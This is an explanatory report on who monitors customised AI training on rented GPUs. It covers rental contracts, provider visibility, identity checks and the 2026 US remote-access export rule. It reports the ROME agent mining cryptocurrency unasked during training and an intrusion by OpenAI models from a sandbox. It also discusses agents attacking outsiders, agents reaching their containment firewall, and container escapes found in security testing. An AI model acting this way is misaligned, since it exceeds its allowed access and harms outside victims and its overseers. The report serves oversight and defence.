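# Who must monitor customised AI training on rented GPUs, and who answers when an agent causes harm

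## Renting GPUs for customised training: the parties and what each can see

Customised training is the further training of an existing AI model for a particular use, such as writing code for one company's software or answering questions about its insurance policies. The work runs on accelerators, chips that do the parallel arithmetic AI models need, and most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs). All but the largest companies have to rent them, according to *Making GPUs Work For You* (2025), a briefing on rental contracts by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The machine's owner can measure the electricity it draws and the traffic it sends, but the customer knows what the job is for, so misuse can go unnoticed. An agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, can also start harmful activity that nobody asked for.

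### The parties

A compute provider is a company that rents out accelerators such as GPUs. The largest are the hyperscalers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Smaller specialists are known as neoclouds. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) counted more than 100 providers. It found that enterprises rent mainly from the hyperscalers and one neocloud, CoreWeave, and that many small, newer firms lacked even basic security certifications.

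The company that rents out a GPU may not own it. Vast.ai's *Rent GPUs* page offers GPUs by the hour, and the company also recruits outside owners to host machines on its marketplace. A reseller may also operate between the cloud provider and the person running code. Oracle's page about dedicated servers features Modal Labs as a customer, and Modal sells computing to its own customers. Modal, rather than Oracle, therefore has an account for each person running code.

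The renter is the customer that runs a training job on the hired machines, usually starting from a base model that someone else developed. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model this way. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor accessed Kimi through a training platform run by Fireworks AI. Three firms were therefore involved in producing one coding agent, not counting the data centre's owner.

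The last party is the outside victim, who has no contract with the renter and may never have heard of it. The victim can be a stranger on the internet or another customer on the same hardware. Some providers separate customers on a shared server only by containers, software partitions that share one operating system. Patel and colleagues strongly advise against this because researchers were finding new ways to break out of GPU containers nearly every month.

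### How customised training puts an agent on the machine

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts them. In supervised fine-tuning, the renter supplies prompts with correct answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to those answers.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper variant. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, which *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes as two small matrices that modify the pretrained weights. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Because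 adapters are so small, many customers can train their own at once while sharing a single copy of the base model.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of fixed answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a version in which the customer writes a grader, a program that scores each answer the model tries. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

When the model also has tools, its attempts include actions as well as text. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on a coding agent named ROME, divides the process into three stages. During the rollout, the model issues an action, such as a terminal command, receives the result and acts again, often for many turns. The reward stage scores the whole sequence. The training stage uses the scores to update the weights, which are then used in the next rollout. According to earlier work that the paper cites, the rollout accounts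 for roughly 70% of the total cost, so most of the spending on such a job goes to running the model rather than updating it.

The actions take place in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to contain mistakes. ROME's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of them at once, and Cursor, quoted by Willison, reported needing hundreds of thousands for its own training. No staff can watch that many sandboxes, and the method depends on the model trying things its trainers did not script. Supervised fine-tuning carries much less of this risk because the job reads a fixed file and executes nothing the model writes. An agent trained with tools can cause an incident before it becomes a product. ROME mined cryptocurrency while still in training on Alibaba Cloud.

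### Four forms of rental

How much a compute provider can see depends on what it rents out. A bare-metal customer gets a whole physical server. A virtual-machine customer gets a simulated server that runs on the provider's hypervisor, the software that divides and controls the physical server. In a managed cluster, the provider also maintains the operating system and the software that assigns jobs to machines. In a managed training service, the customer sends data or training instructions, and the provider does everything else. The table combines the documentation of Oracle, AWS, Google Cloud, CoreWeave and Thinking Machines with the list of providers' records in Heim, Fist and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

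| Form of rental | Operating system | Network | Training data | Model | What the provider can observe without entering the customer's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Renter | Provider controls the connection to the server; renter controls settings on it | Renter | Renter | Hardware ordered, hours of use, power draw, traffic in and out |
| Virtual machine | Renter, above the provider's hypervisor | Provider runs the virtual network; renter sets its own access rules | Renter | Renter | The same, plus processor load; also the machine's memory, if the hypervisor scans it |
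| Managed cluster | Provider supplies the system image and drivers | Provider runs the network; renter sets rules for its own jobs | Renter | Renter | As for bare metal, plus GPU health and the scheduler's record of jobs |
| Managed training service | Provider | Provider | Renter chooses it; provider's servers process it | Provider hosts it; renter directs its training | The training inputs, requests and model outputs that pass through the service |

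On bare-metal servers, the provider can monitor renters best through the network. Oracle installs no software on these servers and handles their networking on a separate card. NVIDIA, which makes such cards, describes a set-up in which the customer's server is untrusted and the card separates it from the data centre's network. CoreWeave uses the same kind of card to filter traffic entering and leaving its machines by address and port, and optionally by application protocol. The card also exports logs, which are hard to tamper with because even a renter with full control of the server cannot reach the card's software.

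Readings from inside the GPU are weaker evidence. Heim and colleagues rate them as difficult to collect on bare metal, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that software under the machine operator's control reads the counters. The operator, who on bare metal is the renter, could invent the figures or replay old ones from a permitted job while another job runs.

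AWS hands the whole GPU to the customer's virtual machine. Ragab's *Capturing GPU Telemetry on the Amazon EC2 Accelerated Computing Instances* explains that most GPU errors inside the machine are therefore not directly visible to AWS's virtualisation layer (the hypervisor). By default, AWS reports processor load and network volume. It reports GPU figures only if the customer configures AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* feature, which relies on an agent (here an ordinary monitoring program) on the customer's server.

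Google goes further. Its hypervisor can read a running virtual machine's memory every 30 minutes and compare it with the signatures of known mining software, without installing anything inside the machine. The scan is part of a premium security package, and customers can switch it off. It does not work on confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it. What Google can see can therefore depend as much on the product the customer buys as on the technology. The scan is also only loosely a form of outside monitoring, because it reads what the customer's programs hold in memory.

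In a managed cluster, CoreWeave supplies the drivers, continuously monitors GPU health, and runs the scheduler and the database that stores the cluster's job descriptions. It can tell that a job started, on which machines and from which software package, but it leaves the contents of the job to the customer.

Providers of managed training services, by contrast, can see the training data, because customers have to send it to them. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* distinguishes two designs. In older services, such as OpenAI's, customers submit data and the provider's own algorithm does the training. Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, lets customers write the algorithm themselves and send it step by step, while the base model and the adapter stay on the company's servers. Customers can download the finished adapter, and the provider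 can't see how they use it after that. The provider's view is also limited during training. If a Tinker customer trains an agent that uses tools, the service generates the agent's commands but the customer's own program runs them elsewhere, so the provider can read the commands but can't see their effects.

The market for these services is shifting towards the second design. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026 and will stop existing customers from creating new jobs on 6 January 2027. Microsoft (2026), however, was still extending its managed reinforcement fine-tuning in April. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a service for open models in which the customer writes the training loop, as with Tinker.

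*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a provider's records cover only its own customers, so when a renter spreads work over several providers, each provider sees only part of it. This gap affects every row of the table.

### Three kinds of misuse

If a provider notices a rented server connecting to a cryptocurrency mining pool, the traffic could come from a dishonest renter, an intruder or an agent that has strayed from its task. Catching each of them early would have required very different methods.

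A renter with harmful aims logs in with a valid password and has reason to falsify the server's reports. Useful evidence therefore has to come from sources outside the renter's control: proof of identity, billing records, power measurements and traffic logs. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data, but warn that they can fake much of their identifying information.

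If an intruder has taken over a renter's account, the renter is a victim too and will usually welcome monitoring. The signs are a strange login, new machines that nobody ordered, or known malicious software in memory. Cryptocurrency mining has long been a common motive. SC Media reported Google's finding that 86% of compromised machines on its cloud were used for mining. ITPro's *Google Cloud adds cryptomining protection following widespread exploitation*, which draws on a report from November 2021, says the mining software often arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in. Only an automatic alarm is fast enough to help. The figures predate today's agents and do not measure how often agents cause such incidents.

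An agent acting outside its task passes both sets of checks, because the customer is who it claims to be, the login is genuine, and the machine is running the job it was rented for. An action that does not fit the task reveals the problem. The compute provider may see the resulting connection in its network logs, but the renter holds the record of the agent's commands and the instructions it had received. The provider cannot easily tell a stray agent from a criminal customer without the renter's log, and the renter may never search its thousands of sandboxes unless the provider alerts it.

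### The proposal that compute providers keep watch

Much of the policy debate starts from *Governing Through the Cloud*, in which Heim and colleagues argued that compute providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They proposed four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects models, data and facilities from theft and attack.
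- As a record keeper, it retains information about who used how much computing power, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- As a verifier, it actively checks who customers are and whether their jobs match what they declared.
- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Record keeping was the easiest to defend on technical grounds, since providers already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance. Verification was harder. According to the paper, a provider could probably recognise large-scale training from outside, but not the particular data or code involved. The check is also not independent when an AI developer owns its data centre, because the company would be verifying itself.

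The proposal only partly fits customised training. Heim and colleagues had in mind the few companies that train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of accelerators, and they wanted providers to ignore the vast majority of other jobs. Most fine-tuning would fall below that scale, although a small job can still produce an agent that attacks someone. Their examples of enforcement include disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, but they rated action against a single model as impossible at the time unless the provider could look at the customer's code or data. They rated closing the whole account as highly feasible, and this may be the only remedy available to a provider that sees only a server's traffic and power draw.

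## What rental contracts require the compute provider and the renter to watch

The contract between a compute provider and a renter largely determines whether the provider must monitor the rented server's traffic and whether the renter must monitor its agent's commands. Most renters accept the provider's standard terms when they open an account. These usually include a main agreement and an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do. Many providers also publish a shared responsibility model, a web page that divides security work between provider and renter. The largest renters negotiate their own contracts. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta are public because it filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

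Nearly all of these documents allow the provider to investigate misuse, but hardly any oblige it to look for misuse in the first place.

### The standard terms compared

AWS spreads its rules over three documents. It last updated its customer agreement on 1 June (AWS, 2026), its service terms, which hold more detailed rules, on 11 May (AWS, 2026), and its acceptable-use policy in July 2021 (AWS, 2021). CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) and *Terms of Service* (2022) are both older than today's agents. Google Cloud's policy is undated but mentions AI agents.

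Among smaller GPU clouds, the relevant documents are GPUhub's *Custom Instance Agreement* and *Anti Mining Agreement* and Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use Policy*, all undated. RunPod runs a marketplace, and its current terms date from 24 March 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. TensorDock, another marketplace, asks both the clients who rent machines and the hosts who supply them to act in good faith (*Acceptable Use Policy*, 2024).

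| Subject | AWS | Google Cloud (acceptable-use policy) | CoreWeave | Smaller clouds and marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptomining | Flat ban | No specific rule | Ban unless CoreWeave gives written permission | GPUhub: ban. Fluidstack: ban without written consent |
| Attacks on others | Ban on violating the security of any network or computer | Ban on illegal use, on spreading malware and on breaking into Google's services | Ban on unauthorised access, probing and scanning | Fluidstack: ban on unlawful, deceptive or harmful activity |
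| Provider's monitoring | AWS "may investigate" suspected violations | No clause | Right to investigate, with no obligation | GPUhub: promise to monitor published content. GPUhub: right to monitor usage for mining |
| Renter's security duty | Configure services properly and secure the account and its content | Keep third parties and end users within the rules | Control access and secure its own environment | RunPod: secure and back up its own content, according to ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service* |
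| Reporting misuse | Cut off any end user known to have broken the terms | No clause | Renter must report violations it knows of or should know of | GPUhub: the company may go to the police |
| Cooperation | Help remedy violations; supply information on request | No clause | Aid investigations of incidents that its account caused | GPUhub: the company works with regulators and police |
| Suspension | Immediate on notice, if AWS reasonably finds a security risk | As the main contract provides | At CoreWeave's good-faith discretion, with no notice period | GPUhub: immediate, on finding illegal content. ConductAtlas on RunPod: power to suspend or terminate |

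### A right to investigate without a duty to detect

CoreWeave's wording is the plainest. It "reserves the right, but has no obligation, to investigate any suspected violation" of which it has actual knowledge. It also rules out any obligation to act at a particular time. If a customer's machine spent a night scanning hospital networks, and CoreWeave's equipment logged the traffic but nobody read the log, CoreWeave would not have broken these terms.

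AWS's "may investigate" has the same effect. AWS also promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide the service or to comply with the law. CoreWeave's standard terms give it much broader powers. It may read and disclose any information it reasonably believes necessary to enforce those terms or to deal with fraud and security problems.

GPUhub comes closest to accepting a duty to monitor. It promises in its agreement on customised services that it "will actively utilize technical means to monitor" the content those services expose. That promise concerns illegal material that a customer puts on the internet, and probably doesn't cover an agent quietly connecting to someone else's server. For mining, GPUhub only reserves a right to monitor.

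CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two companies' chief executives signed in May 2025, requires CoreWeave to monitor its own systems for security breaches, violations and suspicious activity. The clause gives attempted break-ins and unauthorised entry to facilities as examples, so it mainly protects OpenAI from intruders. A lawyer could argue that it also covers an attack launched from OpenAI's servers, because the traffic crosses CoreWeave's equipment. But OpenAI is solely responsible for whatever it runs there, and CoreWeave may not access or intercept OpenAI's data unless legally compelled.

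The renter's duties also mostly concern keeping intruders out. AWS customers must secure their accounts and CoreWeave customers must choose strong passwords, but neither company's general terms expressly require a renter to watch what its own software does. Renters still have indirect reasons to do so. CoreWeave requires a report when the customer "becomes, or should reasonably become, aware" of a suspected violation, so a renter that never searched its agent's logs could still be in breach. CoreWeave's own right to investigate, by contrast, starts from what it actually knows. When AWS judges whether a customer broke its policy, it may consider how the customer tried to prevent or detect prohibited activity.

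The shared responsibility pages do not fill the gap. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the customer responsible for its software, its data, any operating system it installs on a virtual server and its firewall settings. CoreWeave is responsible for the buildings, power, storage, computing hardware and network. An agent's connection to a victim starts in the customer's software and travels through CoreWeave's network, and the document does not settle who should notice it. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of GreenNode, a smaller GPU cloud, lists "Monitoring & Incident Response" as the provider's job, but explains this as monitoring the health of GreenNode's systems and responding to incidents. It leaves customers to monitor their own usage and comply with the law.

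Guidance of this kind may not bind the provider. AWS's *Notices* (2026), attached to its guidance on agentic AI, states that the document creates no commitments and does not modify any customer agreement.

### Acts that no person ordered

The ROME agent mined on Alibaba Cloud although nobody had told it to. If this had happened on AWS, the renter would very probably have been responsible. AWS customers are responsible for all activities under their account "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", except where AWS's own breach caused them. This rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers software that acts unasked. ConductAtlas describes a similar rule at RunPod, where account holders are responsible for all activity under their credentials.

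The AWS clause lists "agents" next to contractors as an example of a third party, using the older legal meaning of a person or company acting on the customer's behalf. AWS's revisions to the agreement in February, May and June 2026 concerned contracting parties, a postal address and tax, and did not address AI agents, according to AWS's *Recent Changes* (2026) and the agreement itself.

CoreWeave deals with accidents more directly. It may suspend a customer even if the violation was unintentional or happened without the customer's authorisation. Some of its bans cover only deliberate acts, such as intentionally overloading a system, but its ban on unauthorised access applies regardless of intent. So does its rule that customers may connect only to hosts and networks they have express permission to communicate with. Read literally, that rule would prohibit an agent from fetching an ordinary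 web page without such permission.

Intention matters more in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta. Meta may not transmit "Malicious Code", defined as code, "agents or programs intended to do harm". An agent whose trainers meant it to be harmless would seem to fall outside this definition, however much damage it did. Meta would still be solely responsible for activity on its account.

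Google is the only one of these companies whose acceptable-use policy mentions AI agents. The policy applies to the use of "Agentic AI Services or AI Agents", which Google defines in its service-specific terms. The sentence about agents appears to be a recent addition, because an earlier Google Cloud policy had nothing between the general bans and the rules for Google Workspace. Whether it covers an agent that a renter trains for itself on plain rented GPUs depends on Google's definitions. The sentence extends the existing bans to agents but does not require anyone to monitor them.

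A CoreWeave customer that lets others run code on the machines it rents is responsible for their violations as well as its own. AWS requires its customers to suspend an end user's access immediately on learning that the user has caused a breach of the contract.

### Reporting and suspension in negotiated contracts

Large customers can negotiate away much of the provider's power to intervene. CoreWeave's standard terms let it suspend a customer it decides in good faith has broken the rules, and block that customer's traffic. Meta's contract still lets CoreWeave limit or suspend the service at its sole discretion to protect the security of its network.

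OpenAI's contract leaves CoreWeave little power to suspend service. CoreWeave may do so if OpenAI asks, a court orders it, or a regulator makes a binding demand. It may also do so for agreed maintenance, events outside its control such as a natural disaster, or unpaid bills. It may not suspend service because OpenAI broke the acceptable-use policy. CoreWeave can't end the contract over unlawful use either, and its only remedy is to have OpenAI cover its losses. If an OpenAI agent attacked a stranger from these servers, CoreWeave would need a request from OpenAI or an official order to suspend service without breaching the contract.

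OpenAI must notify CoreWeave within 72 hours of learning of a security incident that affects CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information. In this contract, a "Security Incident" is roughly a leak of one party's confidential information or an intrusion into a subcontractor's facilities. An agent could attack an outside company without causing either, in which case the 72-hour rule would not apply. Each company is primarily responsible for investigating incidents in its own part of the system.

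The victim may find it harder to get answers when the renter is large. CoreWeave's standard policy allows it to report suspected lawbreaking to the police, regulators or "other appropriate third parties". Under its contract with Meta, CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval before telling third parties about a security incident or matters concerning Meta's information, with exceptions for legal duties. The contract defines that information so broadly that the definition probably covers CoreWeave's own logs of Meta's traffic.

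### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has tried to divide the work in more detail. Its AI Controls Matrix lists specific safeguards, called controls, that an organisation should have in place. The alliance publishes separate audit guidelines for cloud providers, model developers and customers, so the checks for the same control can differ depending on a company's role.

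The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) make cloud providers responsible for controls on risks in their services. Under one guideline, auditors confirm that they can see what automatic action follows when a measurement crosses a threshold. Its example is an "anomaly in tenant resource use", which could include a sudden jump in one customer's GPU use. Another guideline covers throttling or blocking abuse of the provider's programming interfaces. Both go further than the rental contracts, because an auditor would expect working detection and the contracts contain only a right to investigate.

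The matrix fits some forms of rental better than others. One control calls for filtering or blocking AI output that shows unwanted behaviour. Auditors of a cloud provider check whether it tests for output that triggers unsafe actions by other agents. A managed training service can do this, but a bare-metal provider never handles the output, so in practice the renter has to do it.

The matrix binds a company only if a contract or an audit adopts it. The OpenAI contract shows one way to do that, by requiring CoreWeave to keep up with industry security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO. A request for anything stricter counts as a request for a new feature, for which OpenAI would pay extra.

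### Whether providers keep their own side secure

Providers may promise little about detecting misuse, but they do promise to run a secure platform. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested the security of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that they could see information about other customers, break out of containers and virtual machines, and in some cases read other customers' data.

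The worst case was a provider whose customers shared the control software of one cluster. Its programs were more than two years out of date. The testers took an afternoon to build an attack that let one customer run code in another's environment, and they tried it only between two of their own accounts. At another provider, a single misconfigured key gave access to the monitoring records of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. At a third, an error in the internal network settings exposed 532 machine names and endpoints. One provider blamed a missing network key on its rush to hand over the machines.

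The network cards that filter traffic on bare-metal servers can help contain an agent only if the customer can't reach them. NVIDIA ships its BlueField cards in a mode in which the server's administrator is trusted, and here the administrator is the customer. Nanos and colleagues checked a handful of providers and found at least one machine with the path to the card open. An agent with full control of such a machine could in principle reach the firewall meant to contain it. Wiping the server's disk does not clean the card, so tampering could carry over to the next customer.

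On several platforms, the testers used a flaw that NVIDIA had already fixed to escape from a container and gain full control of the virtual machine around it. This extra layer still separated them from other customers, though they did not try to break out of it.

These results show that serious failures occur, but not how common they are. Nanos and colleagues give no failure rate across the 25 companies, and their sample consists of providers that supplied machines for testing. SemiAnalysis also promotes its own audit tool in the article. In every case, the testers either received written confirmation of a fix or verified it themselves within the 90 days they had allowed. The tests covered isolation and patching, and did not measure whether a provider would notice a customer attacking someone else.

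### Clauses to negotiate before training an agent

Small renters may have little choice but to accept standard terms. Squire Patton Boggs sees more room for bargaining as competition grows, but warns that smaller neoclouds may not match the security commitments of the largest clouds. A renter that can negotiate should ask for the following:

- The provider should have to alert the renter, within a fixed time, when it sees traffic to a mining pool or a burst of scanning. The standard terms of AWS and CoreWeave only permit them to investigate.
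- The definition of a security incident should include attacks on outsiders by the renter's own software. Under OpenAI's definition, such an attack may not trigger any notice to CoreWeave. The same clause could allow the provider to warn the victim, which Meta's contract restricts.
- Suspension should start with the affected machines or their outgoing connections. AWS can suspend everything at once, while CoreWeave can hardly suspend OpenAI at all. A power to cut network access would stop most attacks on outsiders without destroying the training run.
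- Both sides should have to preserve logs after an incident. AWS normally leaves a departing customer's content in place for 30 days, but makes no such promise if it ends the contract for cause, which is when the renter would most need the agent's records.
- The contract should state how it treats acts by an AI agent that nobody ordered, including whether the renter gets time to fix the problem. The existing wording either makes the renter responsible for everything or turns on human intention.
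- The renter needs written permission for any security testing its agent will do, and for ordinary web access if the provider's rules are as broad as CoreWeave's. OpenAI's contract recognises its right to probe CoreWeave's systems, which the standard policy forbids without consent. No such clause can authorise tests on other people's systems.
- The provider should commit to patching deadlines, to keeping customers away from its network cards, and to reinstalling the cards' software between customers. The renter should also have the right to test its isolation from other customers, since SemiAnalysis found failures that a security certificate might not reveal.
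- The contract should fix the text of the acceptable-use policy and state which document prevails in a conflict. AWS and CoreWeave can otherwise change their standard terms by posting a new version, and CoreWeave may do so without notifying the customer. OpenAI had the policy attached to its contract.

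## Identity checks on customers and the US rule on remote access

A contract that makes the renter responsible for its account is of little use to a victim if nobody knows who the renter is. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a company verifies who a customer is, and who owns it, before or during service. Banks have long had to run such checks, but US compute providers have no equivalent general duty. However, since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has required data centres and the companies that supply their AI chips to find out whether large customers are based in, or owned from, China or certain other countries.

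### How an identity check works

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule on how cloud companies should check their customers' identities. If a company in Singapore applied to rent 1,000 H100s, NVIDIA chips widely used for training AI models, the provider would first collect the company's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. It would also record the IP addresses from which the company manages its account. The proposal covered only foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone.

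The provider then verifies these details, for example by checking a company register and the signer's passport. A working credit card is weak evidence because it shows only that somebody can pay.

Ownership is harder to establish. The register may show that the Singapore company belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, whose records may show that a firm headquartered in Shenzhen owns 60% of the holding company. The provider has to follow this chain to the ultimate parent, a company that no other company controls, or to the beneficial owners. The 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as someone who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. Five relatives with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold, so the provider would need to notice that they act together.

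The provider also checks all these names against government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US technology. If a name matches, the provider stops the sale or refers it to a lawyer.

Other signs call for closer review without proving anything. The applicant may have no website or staff, pay from an unrelated company's account, or log in from a country it did not mention. A small customer may suddenly want a hundred times as many chips. The provider can then ask the customer to explain the project, but it will mostly have to take the customer's word, because hardware readings can only partly confirm the declared use.

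### Resellers, stolen accounts and split purchases

If the Singapore company rents from a reseller such as Modal Labs, the data centre's owner has verified only the reseller. The 2024 proposal dealt with this by requiring US cloud companies to make sure their foreign resellers ran identity checks too. Each further reseller adds another company whose checks the provider has to trust.

A thief using a stolen account can also get past the check, because the provider verified the real owner. It would help to repeat the check when a customer orders far more machines than usual, and a verified telephone number gives the provider someone to call. The July 2026 intrusion had a similar complication. The OpenAI models worked from a Modal customer's sandbox, so Modal's account records would have led an investigator to that customer rather than to OpenAI.

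Customers can also stay below a reporting threshold by dividing an order among several providers. Bank customers can do the same with cash deposits, but banks report suspicious deposits to a central government office that can combine the reports. Compute providers have no such office to report to. Splitting an order makes large training runs less efficient, because they work best on chips with very fast connections between them. It matters much less for work that consists of thousands of separate agent sandboxes.

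### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the banking model to AI policy in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that the US government set a threshold of computing power, adjust it as technology changed, and require providers to identify customers above it. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while an exported chip cannot be taken back. Like *Governing Through the Cloud*, their scheme would not have affected developers of less advanced models.

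The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal went further by applying identity checks to foreign customers of any size. It would also have required US providers to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Because this requirement depended on what the model could do, a provider would have needed to know something about the training job as well as the customer.

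The proposal does not appear to have become a binding rule. *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (The Asia Group, December 2024) still described it as a proposal that the department might update by the end of the year. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting of training runs but left in place a 2021 order that called for the identity checks. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, IANS, 2026). The bill would be of little use if a compulsory scheme already existed. Compulsory reporting also faces constitutional objections, mainly about government searches.

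California's legislature tried to regulate the operators of large computing clusters directly. Its bill SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, would have required them to act whenever a customer used enough computing power to train one of the very large models the bill covered. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
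- keep the internet addresses used to access the cluster
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was training or running there

These duties applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 H100s working with eight-bit numbers. Customised training normally needs far fewer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

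The shutdown duty would have been the most useful part of the bill in an incident caused by an agent, because it required an operator to have a working way to stop the customer's model. Most rental contracts only give the provider permission to stop it.

### Who needs a licence under the 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But it had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a country such as Malaysia. In its announcement of the new rule, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers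 from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

The new provision is section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule's introduction, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), explains that a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips within a foreign country under two conditions:

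- The company has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a customer of the kind described in the second condition.
- The customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

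The location of the data centre does not affect whether a customer counts as Chinese. A Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen counts as Chinese even if the chips it rents are in Norway. A company headquartered in Texas with a Chinese founder does not count as Chinese, although BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

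The duty to obtain a licence falls first on the company that ships the chips, which may be a chipmaker, a server manufacturer or a distributor. That company has to know who will eventually rent the chips, so it will ask the data centre. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Because officials can infer this awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts, a seller is not protected simply because it never asked.

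A data centre operator may itself need a licence if its customers change. Suppose an operator in Norway bought its chips for European customers and later wants to lease 1,000 H100s to a company from Shanghai. The rule treats the lease as a new transfer, and the operator must get a licence first. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

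Data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case. Morrison Foerster called the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may also face disputes over past service. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that NVIDIA warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

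The rule has one exception based on how the chips are used, which covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A provider relying on this exception needs to know what its customer is running. But a company could describe an agent-training job as work on product recommendations, and the provider would have little means of checking this on a bare-metal server.

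BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that they will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required reports are made. A GPU cloud in one of the five countries may therefore have to deal with US licensing even if it has no Chinese customers.

### Working out the threshold

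A data centre provides a "significant" volume when the total processing performance (TPP) available to the listed customers exceeds 12,000,000. TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The formula is in a technical note to the export regulations:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same. In a January 2026 rule on sales to China, BIS (2026) gives the newer H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000.

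About 760 H100s, with a TPP of 15,800 each, reach the threshold of 12,000,000. That is 95 servers with eight chips each. NVIDIA's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough.

Most customised training is far smaller. A renter using low-rank adaptation can often work on a single server. Full fine-tuning takes much more memory because the chips must hold the weights, the pending changes to them and the training program's running averages. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the job needs at least 14 of them, which in practice means two servers. Kimi K2.5, the base model for Cursor's Composer 2, has about a trillion weights and would need at least 200 H100s.

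| Job | H100s or equivalent | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation on one server | 8 | 126,000 | 1% |
| Full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights | 16 | 253,000 | 2% |
| Full fine-tuning of a model with a trillion weights | 200 | 3.2 million | 26% |
| DeepSeek's original training of its V3 model | 2,048 | 32 million | 270% |

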